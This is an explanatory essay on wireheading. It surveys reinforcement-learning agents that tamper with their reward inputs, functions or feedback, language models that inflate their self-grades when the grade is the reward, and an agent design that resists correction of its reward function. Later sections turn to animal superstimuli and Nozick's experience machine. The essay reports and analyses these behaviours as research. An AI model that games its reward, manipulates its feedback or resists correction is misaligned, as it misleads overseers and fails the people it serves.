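A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward that arrives with its observations, sets the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. It does not know in advance that its world contains a box, so it has to weigh the chances. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence and *m* the average reward it expects to earn honestly. Trying the box is worth at least *P*, because a working box pays 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pm* + (1 − *P*), even if we generously assume that honest behaviour earns the full reward of 1 in a world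 without a box. Trying the box is therefore better once

*P* > 1 / (2 − *m*)

If honest work gives an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Exploration can bring *P* as close to 1 as necessary, so raising the reward for honest work only delays the switch to the box.

A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with each step of delay. Ring and Orseau argued that this agent also uses the box, because it can program the box to show evidence of success. If faking the evidence takes one step and doing the job takes five, a 1 in 16 chance that the box exists is enough to justify trying it. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by correctly predicting its next observation, uses the box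 to make its observations perfectly predictable.

The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. Because it wrote the box's program, it learns very little from the output about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argued only that an ideal version of the agent, which already knows its environment, would not use the box consistently, and they offered informal arguments for most of their results.

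Ring and Orseau compared the box with drug use, but noted that the reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward, so it still sees the world clearly and reasons as well as before. They thought the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents were closer to human drug users, because those agents have to replace what they see and so can no longer perceive the world.

They also considered what happens if the world can alter the agent's own code. An agent whose box supplies a constant reward of 1 can lose that reward only if the world alters the code that keeps the box running. In a simplified case, the agent's best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Unlike Niven's addict, who starved in an armchair, such a machine would look after its power supply.

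### Utility over a model of the world

The three agents that use the box all score themselves on what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) instead proposed an agent that infers a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. He gives the example of being content because he believes his dogs, who are out of sight, are resting in the kitchen. Since he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are.

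Hibbard worked through a small example in which three on-off variables run through a repeating sequence, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees only two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly states the third. It can also overwrite what it sees.

The agent gains nothing by overwriting its observations, so it leaves them alone because it needs them to guess correctly. Its expected score is the probability that its guess is right, which stays close to 1 as long as it keeps watching. If it overwrites its observations, its model includes the fact that it did so, and the fake observations carry no information about the hidden variable. Each step without real observations adds another chance that the sequence has jumped, so the expected score gradually falls towards 0.5, the score for guessing at random.

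Everitt and Hutter showed that if an agent's utility depends only on parts of the world other than the distortion *d*, then *d* drops out of the agent's calculation. In the chess example, such an agent cares about the position on the board. A utility function that favours self-delusion has to include the distortion, as *u*(*s*) = *d*(*v*(*s*)) does, where *v* is the original reward. An agent with that utility function has a model of the world, but it values only the reading on its own sensor.

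Hibbard's design has limits, some of which he pointed out himself. He demonstrated it with examples but did not prove it for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. If they write "John Smith is healthy", the agent must later find what matches John Smith and health in its model, and it may fail.

The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. That is a fair reply for large errors, which tend to show up quickly. But a model that is accurate about physical objects can still be wrong about whether anyone cares how a person's week went. The kind of agent Hibbard describes has no incentive to create a false belief, but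 a false belief it already holds can satisfy it as well as a true one.

A harder problem arises when the agent has to learn what to value. Everitt and Hutter described a chess program that assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being bad (−1) and 1/3 to losing being good (+1). It can either lose or reach a neutral position, which is worth 0 on both hypotheses. Losing without tampering has an expected value of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program should choose the neutral position. But it could also lose and fix its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the hypothesis that losing is good. The program can predict that it will then be certain of that hypothesis, so it values the plan at 1. By fixing the sensor, it would tamper with its own evidence about what is worth wanting.

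The proposed remedy is to forbid some actions. The agent may take an action only if the probability it assigns to observing each reward matches the probability implied by its current beliefs about the goal. After a loss, those beliefs give a reward of 1 a probability of one-third. Rigging the sensor would make that reward certain, so the rule forbids that plan. In a toy simulation with 20 possible states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which distortion made the observed reward the maximum of 3. Under most settings, none of the actions permitted to the restricted agent involved any distortion.

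### Tampering with the function, the input or the feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) divides reward tampering into three types, according to whether the agent interferes with the reward function, the input to that function, or the feedback that trains it. It illustrates all three with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid, earning 1 for each diamond in a goal area and losing 1 for each rock there.

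In **reward function tampering**, the agent changes the rule that turns states into rewards. In one version of the grid, the agent can walk to a square that switches the value of a rock from −1 to +1. A goal area holding one diamond and three rocks then gives a reward of 4 instead of −2. Everitt and Hutter put Olds and Milner's rats in this category.

In **input tampering**, the rule is unchanged but receives false information. The agent might glue a picture of a diamond to its camera. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The delusion box is also input tampering, and Everitt and Hutter gave virtual reality headsets as a human example.

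In **feedback tampering**, the agent influences the person whose judgements train the reward function. Suppose the user wants diamonds, an expert has told the agent so, and the agent has two moves left. Each attempt to find a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, so two attempts have an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The agent could instead use its first move to ask a fool, who always answers "rock", and its second to collect a rock, which always succeeds. Because the latest feedback favours rocks, this plan gives a reward of 1. The reward function correctly follows the feedback, but the user gets a rock instead of the diamonds they wanted.

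Tyler's distinction between taking the reward directly and faking the input doesn't clearly cover the fool, because nobody has touched the counter and the agent really does have a rock. Armstrong's definition handles this case better because it includes the people who decide the reward in the measurement channel.

The remedies also differ by type. An agent that judges every future by its current reward function has no reason to flip the rock switch, since that function would still score the rocks at −1. An agent that judges the fool's plan by the expert's original feedback values it at 0 and looks for diamonds instead. For false inputs, rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world, as Hibbard suggested, can work if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

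The first of these remedies can also make the agent resist correction. If the agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing the function, including a user who wants to correct a mistake. Designers can build the agent to ignore this change in its behaviour, and it will then accept correction. But it may still start something that nobody can stop afterwards, such as a diamond factory that keeps running after the user has enough diamonds.

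### Language models that grade their own work

In November 2025 Africa and Ting tested whether language models would exploit control over their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds under each of three arrangements. In the control arrangement, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the self-grading arrangement, the model's grade was the reward. The last two used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from tying the reward to the grade.

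On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon gave itself about 0.95, while its outside score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score, which was about 0.92 with self-grading and about 0.55 in the honest arrangement. More than half of the inflation therefore appeared even when the model had nothing to gain from it, and was presumably overconfidence. Linking the grade to reward added the other 0.37.

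Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20, and Africa and Ting suggested that models wirehead more when a task is ambiguous. They may be right, but their measure would tend to show this pattern anyway, because a hard task leaves more room for inflation whether or not it is ambiguous. Grades cannot exceed 1, so a model that gets three-quarters of its answers right can inflate by at most 0.25, while a model that scores 0.05 can inflate by up to 0.95.

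The self-grading arrangement is also an extreme case of the formal model. The observed reward was whatever grade the model gave itself, so a good answer did not increase it, and it is not very surprising that Llama's summaries became poor. Mistral's arithmetic held up, which Africa and Ting took as a sign that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add and nothing in the training removed that ability. The experiment is good evidence that training can lead a model to inflate its grade when the grade is the reward, but it is little evidence of how a model would behave if honest work were also rewarded.

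### A need that the agent can reset

Metoyer's experiment of November 2026 did make honest work pay. His agent's reward at each step is the fall in its drive *D*, the sum of its three squared needs, which the button resets to zero. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel:

(*D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*<sub>1</sub>) + (*D*<sub>1</sub> − *D*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (*D*<sub>*T*−1</sub> − *D*<sub>*T*</sub>) = *D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*<sub>*T*</sub>

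The drive starts at 0.75 and cannot go below zero, so total relief cannot exceed 0.75, however many times the agent presses the button. Completing the task earns a separate reward of up to 1. In all 200 layouts of the key-and-door task that Metoyer checked, the best route that finished the task was worth at least 1.46 in total. This agent therefore does worse if it neglects its task, unlike the chess program, which does better by cheating.

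The agents neglected the task anyway. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and counted a training run as successful if the agent ended up completing at least 90% of its episodes. The button reduced the number of successful runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. Agents with the button typically collected about 0.69 to 0.72 of the available 0.75 in relief and almost nothing for the task. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of episodes. In another task, which involves a key, a locked door and a ball, the button reduced the successes from 20 of 20 to none.

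If these agents had chosen at random among their seven actions, they would have pressed the button on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when the needs grew faster, so they were not pressing it constantly like Olds's rats. Their behaviour as a whole stayed close to random, and Metoyer thinks it safer to say that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper. Pressing the button is wireheading on most definitions, but these agents did not weigh the button against the task and prefer it.

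The button caused the damage. In one comparison on the key-and-door task, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20, because relieving them led the agent towards the key and the door. Adding the button as well reduced it to 1 of 20, so agents did worse with a satisfaction signal they could reset than with none.

### Charging for the button

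Metoyer then subtracted a fixed cost from the agent's reward for each press.

| Cost per press | Successful runs out of 20 | Steps spent pressing (median) | Length of episode (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

A penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button was enough for the agents to learn the task in all 20 runs, though they learned more slowly than agents without a button. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 runs would succeed. In 7 of the 20 runs, the agent still pressed the button at least once per episode on average, so the penalty worked without eliminating pressing.

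The change may have come between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press because, at the higher penalty, pressing as often would have lost the agents more than they gained. At 0.01, they pressed about 27 times an episode, which lost them 0.27 and brought relief worth up to 0.75. At 0.1, the same number of presses would have lost them 2.7. Metoyer also calculated, on a smaller grid and with only two of the needs, that an ideal agent would stop pressing once the penalty exceeded about 0.011 per press.

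Such a small penalty would not deter the chess program. It gains 0.8 by rewiring its sensor, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.8 to make honest play the better choice. Metoyer's penalty could be small because completing the task was already the best strategy, and the penalty only had to outweigh any gain from careless pressing. It also depended on counting every press and subtracting the penalty from a part of the reward that the button could not reset, which a designer cannot do without knowing where the button is.

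### Why the cap did not protect the task

Some AI researchers favour goals that an agent can satisfy, as a meal satisfies hunger, because an agent that can have enough has less reason to go to extremes to get more. Metoyer's cap limits what the agent can gain by cheating, but if cheating supplies nearly all of that amount, the agent has little left to gain by doing the task.

Under the reward formula, if the need to pick things up is at 0.5, picking up the key relieves it completely and earns a reward of 0.5² = 0.25. If a recent button press has left the need at 0.05, picking up the key earns only 0.05² = 0.0025, a hundredth as much. An untrained agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full-length episode, so its needs are nearly always low. As a result, the small rewards that should lead it to the key and the door almost disappear.

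Metoyer also suggests that frequent relief drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal, though he has not tested this. The training records are consistent with his explanation. All but one of the 80 runs with a free button reached the goal at some point, typically after about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it, while the other 70 had reached the goal by luck and learned nothing from it.

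Agents can still avoid the task when the button is removed. When the needs grew quickly, many of these agents took up the key-dropping that Metoyer calls farming. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. Farming was a poor strategy even by the agents' own reward, because it left their other needs unmet. It never became a lasting habit in the task with the ball, so it seems to depend heavily on the details of the task.

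These agents failed in nearly the opposite way from the 1986 patient, who kept demanding more current. Their needs were so easy to relieve that nothing pushed them towards the task. Similarly, a product that relieved someone's loneliness every night could stop her from ringing her sister, even if it wasn't addictive.

We cannot infer how often this happens to people from two grid tasks and one learning method, with a button that was always within reach. Like Hibbard's agent, people can also act on their model of the world when no feeling prompts them. Someone who cares about her sister and knows they have not spoken for a month has a reason to call her even when she feels fine.

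## Oversized eggs, sweet food and other exaggerated cues

Unlike Metoyer's button, which changed the agent's needs from inside, most products that satisfy people work from outside, by giving the senses something that looks, sounds or tastes like what the person wants. Biologists have studied an extreme form of this in animals, called a superstimulus or supernormal stimulus. It is an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object does.

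The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who did much of the early work, argued that an animal's inborn responses depend on only a few of the features it can see. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) calls these features "sign stimuli". A male stickleback guarding its territory attacks a crude model with a red belly far more fiercely than a realistic one without red. A robin attacks a tuft of red feathers but ignores a stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Herring gulls will sit on all sorts of rounded objects. One that found a bright red wooden egg in its nest kept starting to sit on it because of its shape, then breaking off to peck at it because of its colour.

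### Fake eggs and striped rods

An animal that responds to only a few features of an object may respond even more strongly to a fake that exaggerates them than to the real thing. Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen's, tested this by taking about 200 fake eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. His team mostly watched whether a gull would roll a fake egg back into its nest.

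Baerends and Drent (1982), in *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, reported how gulls responded to dummy eggs from half to twice the length of a normal egg. The gulls were more likely to retrieve bigger dummies, though they also had a weaker preference for the normal size, which Baerends and Drent put down to fear of the largest ones. The gulls preferred green to brown, although their own eggs are usually close to brown, and they liked many small, dark speckles. These preferences added up, so that a densely speckled green dummy one and a half times the size of a normal egg was clearly more effective than real eggs. Dummies that imitated real eggs did worse than real ones, so the gulls must also have been responding to something the imitations lacked.

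Gull chicks peck at a parent's bill to make it bring up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that herring gull chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, though it looks very little like a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a related species, using incubator-hatched chicks less than two days old that had never seen a parent. Three of the experiments compared the rod with a card model of an adult's head.

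| Other models in the experiment | Chicks | Pecks at the head in 30 seconds | Pecks at the rod in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head seen from below | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 |
| Heads with one feature of the rod added | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Heads with three features of the rod added | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 |

The rod's advantage was 27% in the first experiment and 101% in the second. In the third it was 9%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Ross-Smith suggested that the other models in the third experiment were so attractive that the chicks pecked more in general, including at the ordinary head. If so, the size of a superstimulus effect depends partly on what else the animal has recently seen.

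It is also unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith's chicks pecked no more at a model of that view than at a model of the side view. Ross-Smith found some support for the idea that the rod resembles worms and other food suitable for young chicks. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks called to model heads but were almost silent while pecking at rods, as if the rod were food and not a parent. The response may also be an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. A superstimulus can therefore be easy to demonstrate even when nobody is sure what natural cue it exaggerates.

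### Beetles and beer bottles

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with "stubbies", short brown beer bottles that then had small bumps near the base. Female beetles are golden brown with dimpled backs. They are also larger than the males and cannot fly, as National Geographic notes, so the males fly around looking for them on the ground.

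After finding a few beetles on discarded bottles, Gwynne and Rentz set out four stubbies in the open. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and each stayed until the biologists removed it. One male held on to a bottle while ants bit his genitals. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the stubbies' colour and to the light reflected by their bumps.

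The beetles clearly made a mistake, but the evidence that the bottle was a superstimulus is weaker. Males would have to respond more strongly to a bottle than to a female, and Gwynne and Rentz compared bottles only with other bottles. No one had studied whether the mistake was reducing the beetle population, though it certainly harmed some individuals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz said that ants dragged beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

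### Peak shift

Ross-Smith's chicks had almost no experience to learn from, but learning can produce a similar effect, which psychologists call peak shift. If an animal learns that one cue brings a reward and a similar cue does not, it may respond most strongly to a new cue that differs from the unrewarded one slightly more than the rewarded cue does.

Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking at a 4 cm square and nothing for pecking at a 3 cm square. In the usual explanation, which *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* applies to pigeons trained with coloured lights, the pigeon becomes most attracted to the 4 cm square and most averse to the 3 cm square. The attraction and the aversion both spread to squares of similar sizes, and the pigeon's response to each square depends on its attraction minus its aversion. The numbers below are invented to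 illustrate this.

| Side of square | Attraction | Aversion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 cm | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 cm | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 cm | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 cm | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The pigeon pecks most at the 5 cm square, which it has never seen. Attraction is strongest at 4 cm, but that square is close enough to the 3 cm square to share some of the aversion to it. At 6 cm the attraction has faded, so making the square even larger no longer increases pecking.

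Peak shift can be modest. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees visited the shifted cue about as often as the rewarded one. The effect is more complicated in people because they can also learn a rule such as "choose the larger one". *When time matters* describes an account in which peak shift appears in humans when some people follow such a rule and others go by similarity.

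Some researchers regard peak shift and inborn superstimuli as essentially the same. Learning matters for human products because it could make people respond strongly to exaggerated versions of things too recent for evolution to have prepared them for.

### What separates a bottle from an electrode

On the direct-stimulation definition, a beetle that tries to mate with a bottle is not a wirehead, because the bottle acts through the beetle's senses, while an electrode bypasses them. The beetle's eyes work normally, and its brain presumably processes a brown, dimpled surface as it would a female's back. The beetle makes a mistake because shiny brown dimples were a reliable sign of a female only until people began littering with bottles that have them too.

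The difference is smaller if we look at measurement. The bottle gives the beetle's eyes a false input, much as the domes of Armstrong's weather-controlling AI do to the barometers inside them. The detectors work in both cases, but faking a detector's input is one way of taking control of a measurement channel.

However, the AI built the domes to raise the reading, while the beetle came across a bottle that nobody had designed to attract it. Armstrong's definition requires the agent to manipulate the channel, so it does not cover an animal that has merely been fooled. By contrast, someone who buys a sweetener knows how it affects the tongue and buys it for that reason, and the manufacturer designed it to have that effect. Human superstimuli can therefore be closer to wireheading than the animal cases that inspired the concept of superstimuli.

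### Chocolate, diet cola and contraception

For most of human history, a sweet or fatty taste was a good sign that food contained energy. A chocolate bar is sweeter and fattier than nearly anything our ancestors found, so it fits the description of a superstimulus well. But it also provides the energy that a hungry hiker needs.

Suppose an office worker who wants to lose weight eats a chocolate bar every afternoon. The taste still correctly indicates energy, but she already has more than she needs. Her case resembles that of the AI that really did raise the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, since the energy she gets is real. Eating the chocolate may be bad for her, but calling it wireheading would misdescribe the problem.

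Diet cola is a purer case of a fake input, because it has the sweetness of sugar with almost none of the energy. Yet most people who drink it want precisely that. They want a sweet taste without the calories, and they get both parts of what they want. Compare them with a man adrift on a raft with a crate of diet cola, who keeps drinking it because the sweetness makes him feel fed. He needs energy and wants it, and he is getting only the feeling that usually comes with it. The drink and its effect on the tongue are the same in both cases, so the difference has to lie in what the drinker wants. (Critics who call AI companions social junk food presumably have something closer to the man on the raft in mind, since junk food does contain energy.)

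With contraception, even the input is real. The couple are having sex with each other, and the only thing missing is a pregnancy they don't want. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, so if evolution's "goal" is the standard, the couple are enjoying the signal while preventing what it is for. By that standard, recreational sex and sex after menopause count as wireheading. A sperm donor with a hundred children he will never meet counts as a great success, even if he had no interest in having children and donated only for the money.

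This is a strong reason to use the agent's own goals instead. The history of a desire explains why we have it, but doesn't give anyone a reason to have more children. The evolutionary standard also misses some harms. The office worker may want to lose weight so that she can be active at 80, long after she could have children. She has good reason to care about her health at that age, even though selection has little to do with it.

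In the table, the standard is the person's own goals. For the beetle, the table assumes that the goal is mating with a female.

| Case | Direct stimulation | Utility gap | Measurement channel | Tyler's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle mounts a bottle | no | yes | no, the beetle manipulates nothing | neither, since the beetle did not fake the input |
| Chocolate, for someone who wants to eat less | no | yes | no | neither |
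| Diet cola, for someone who wants only the taste | no | no | no | neither |
| Diet cola, for the man on the raft | no | yes | yes | fakes the input |
| Sex with contraception | no | no | no | neither |

If we judged by evolutionary goals, the utility-gap and measurement-channel verdicts for contraception would both change to "yes". Both verdicts for the ordinary diet cola drinker would also change to "yes" if we took the purpose of a sweet tooth to be finding energy.

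### The best case for evolution's standard

A better defence of the evolutionary standard than the claim that natural things are good is that it doesn't depend on what a creature wants. The cues around a person shape her wants, so if wants are the standard, a product that creates a strong enough want for itself will always pass. The beetle, if it wants anything, seems to want to stay on the bottle, so judged by its wants, it is doing well until the ants arrive. Evolutionary function lets us say that something has gone wrong even while the creature is getting what it wants.

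This is partly right, because nobody designed hunger or loneliness, and their evolutionary function is often the best evidence of what they track. Knowing that function can also alert people to risks. If hunger tracks a shortage of energy, someone who suppresses it may have problems that she did not foresee and would mind very much.

But knowing what a signal tracks doesn't tell us whether it is bad for the signal to stop tracking it. The couple using contraception know the biological function of sex, and preventing it need not be a loss to them. The worry about manufactured wants is also weaker if "the person's own goals" means what she would endorse on reflection, rather than whatever she reaches for. The 1986 patient reached for her stimulator but also begged others to limit her access to it. The office worker can likewise want the chocolate and wish that she didn't. In both cases, we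 can criticise the product for working against what the person would endorse on reflection, without mentioning genes.

The beetle presumably has no reflective goals, so we can judge its behaviour only by biological function or by its welfare, if it has any. Being eaten by ants is bad on either measure. The defence is strongest when a product changes what a person wants even on reflection. We can then no longer use her own goals as an independent check, but it doesn't follow that we should use reproduction instead.

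### From gulls to television

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued in a 2010 book that superstimuli govern human behaviour as powerfully as they govern the behaviour of other animals. Her examples include junk food and television, which she thinks exaggerates social cues such as laughter and smiling faces. Her claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence from gulls.

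Baerends and Ross-Smith changed one feature at a time and counted the birds' responses. The evidence for people is often less direct. Ross-Smith cites a 2006 study by Costa and Corazza as showing that people prefer exaggerated physical features. Costa and Corazza compared 776 portraits with photographs of people of similar age and the same sex, and found that the painted eyes and lips were larger and rounder. This shows that artists exaggerate these features, but not that viewers respond more strongly to the paintings than to real faces, much less that anyone neglects real people as a result.

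Tinbergen's own work gives another reason for caution, because he thought that only inborn responses depend on a few sign stimuli. In one experiment he described, a male cichlid fish raised alone would court a silvery ball, but experience had made males raised among their own kind so much more selective that they would not court any model, however accurate. People have years of experience with faces and conversation, so a crude exaggeration may affect them less than it affects a newly hatched gull.

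Exaggeration does not always work on birds either. Cuckoos leave their eggs in other birds' nests, and biologists have long treated the cuckoo chick's intense begging calls as a superstimulus for its foster parents. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played these calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, the swallows did not bring more food, and the males brought less. If a call that works on one species fails on another, we cannot assume that a principle from gull eggs applies to television.

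Superstimulus explanations can also easily become circular. Someone might call a popular television series a superstimulus because people watch a lot of it, and then say that people watch it because it is a superstimulus. A strong response does not show that any single cue is exaggerated. Tinbergen observed that the sight of food, lively company and an attractive table all increase a person's appetite, and a series might likewise be appealing because it combines several ordinary attractions. To test the claim, researchers would have to name the cue in advance, vary it while keeping everything else the same, and compare the results with the response to the natural version.

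Sweetness comes closest to this standard, because a manufacturer can change a food's sweetness without changing its calories. Media and conversation are much harder to break into parts. For these, "superstimulus" is a reasonable hypothesis about why people are drawn to a product, but we can't infer from it whether they are getting what they want from the product.

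## The experience machine and the drug that creates its own demand

A product can strongly attract people without giving them what they want. Two philosophical thought experiments illustrate different ways it can fail them. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that makes people feel they have what they want when they do not. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that makes people want it each morning and then satisfies that desire.

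### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain so that the user seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. The user chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While inside, the user believes the experiences are real. Ring and Orseau's delusion box similarly shows an artificial agent whatever it likes. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs the user to stay outside. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for life, and thought they would not.

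Robert Nozick gave three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Third, many people want contact with something deeper than a world made by other people.

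Nozick then imagined machines that would fill these gaps. A transformation machine would make you brave, and a result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He thought people would still object, because the machines would be living their lives for them. Whether the result machine can give someone what they want depends on exactly what they want. It can fulfil a doctor's wish for malaria to disappear, but not her wish to be the one who gets rid of it.

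In 1989 Nozick added a case that needs no technology. A man is happy all his life because he believes that critics admire his art, his partner is faithful and his children love him, but they are all deceiving him and he never finds out. Nozick pointed out that few of us would want such a life for our children. The man enjoys his family's love because he thinks it is real, so he spends his life with felt satisfaction but without want-fulfilment, as the father misled by the airline's app did for a shorter time.

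Philosophers have used the machine mainly against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism were true, the machine would offer a better life than almost anyone now has, and refusing it would be a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that a majority's refusal does not prove the majority right. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't is not necessarily making a mistake. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about reality because it is worth caring about. This version fails if something else explains the refusals better.

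### What people choose

Most people refuse the original machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to build a version of the scenario that was relatively free of bias, and tested Nozick's own version for comparison. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that only 16% of 79 people would plug in. About a third of those who refused had ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

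In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by telling students to imagine that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports a sample of 24 students for each version, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results.

| What the students learned about their real lives | Chose reality |
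|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, whether it is real or virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences.

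The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13%, which is poor evidence of attachment to the status quo because anyone who dislikes prison has a reason to stay in the machine. The Monaco result is better evidence, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But the 54% is evidence against it, because they would have given up the only life they remembered for a real one they knew nothing about.

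Weijers changed Nozick's scenario in steps. Removing distractions raised the share of people who chose the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger raised it by another 12. In the final version the stranger, Boris, had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, so neither was the status quo. This raised the share by about 12 more points, to 54.5% of 82 people.

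These steps allow a rough estimate of how much the status quo matters. In the original scenario, 84% refused. The final step, which dealt specifically with the status quo, lowered refusals by 12 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger may also have lowered them by loosening people's attachment to their own lives. If that was its whole effect, the two steps together attribute 24 points to the status quo. Attachment to the status quo would explain between one-seventh and two-sevenths of the refusals, depending on how much of the stranger effect is counted.

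De Brigard's results suggest an effect of similar size. If 84% choose reality when they start outside the machine and 54% when they start inside, and the attachment is equally strong in both directions, then it shifts the share choosing reality by 15 points either way from an underlying 69%. But the two studies asked small groups of students different questions, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

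Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his real one. People who chose the machine for him may have valued reality but thought so much extra pleasure mattered more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

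Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference would have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 explained the choice that way. A harder objection is that Boris gave up nothing for reality in this version, so anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality mattered had a reason to choose it. Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight. Weijers's result is a better guide to how much, because about half the people in his study would have traded reality for a much more enjoyable life, at least on someone else's behalf.

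Hindriks and Douven tested less drastic technologies in 2018. According to the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024), about 70% of their participants rejected the machine, but 53% would take an "experience pill" and 89% would take a pill that improved their functioning. The experience pill makes life feel much better without changing what a person perceives. Swallowing a pill is less disruptive than entering a tank, but all three options would change someone's present life, so attachment to the status quo cannot easily explain the whole difference in acceptance. The experience pill is closer to the mood lift Pearce proposes than to Nozick's machine. It could still detach feelings from events if it made bad news feel as good as good news.

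Inglis's 2021 study comes closest to Anna's electrode. Participants at a Chinese university imagined a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world, and a future in which every sentient being uses one. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want. Because the question was about everyone, some participants may have been making a moral judgement instead of considering what would be good for the user.

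### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can accept all these figures and still recommend the machine because, in her view, it leaves nothing unsatisfied. The user enjoys friendship and achievement, and even has the feeling of being in touch with reality, which Nozick admitted the machine could supply. Whatever is still missing will never affect the user's experience. If someone objects that the user's friends are not real, the hedonist can ask how this makes his life worse for him, since he will never be lonely.

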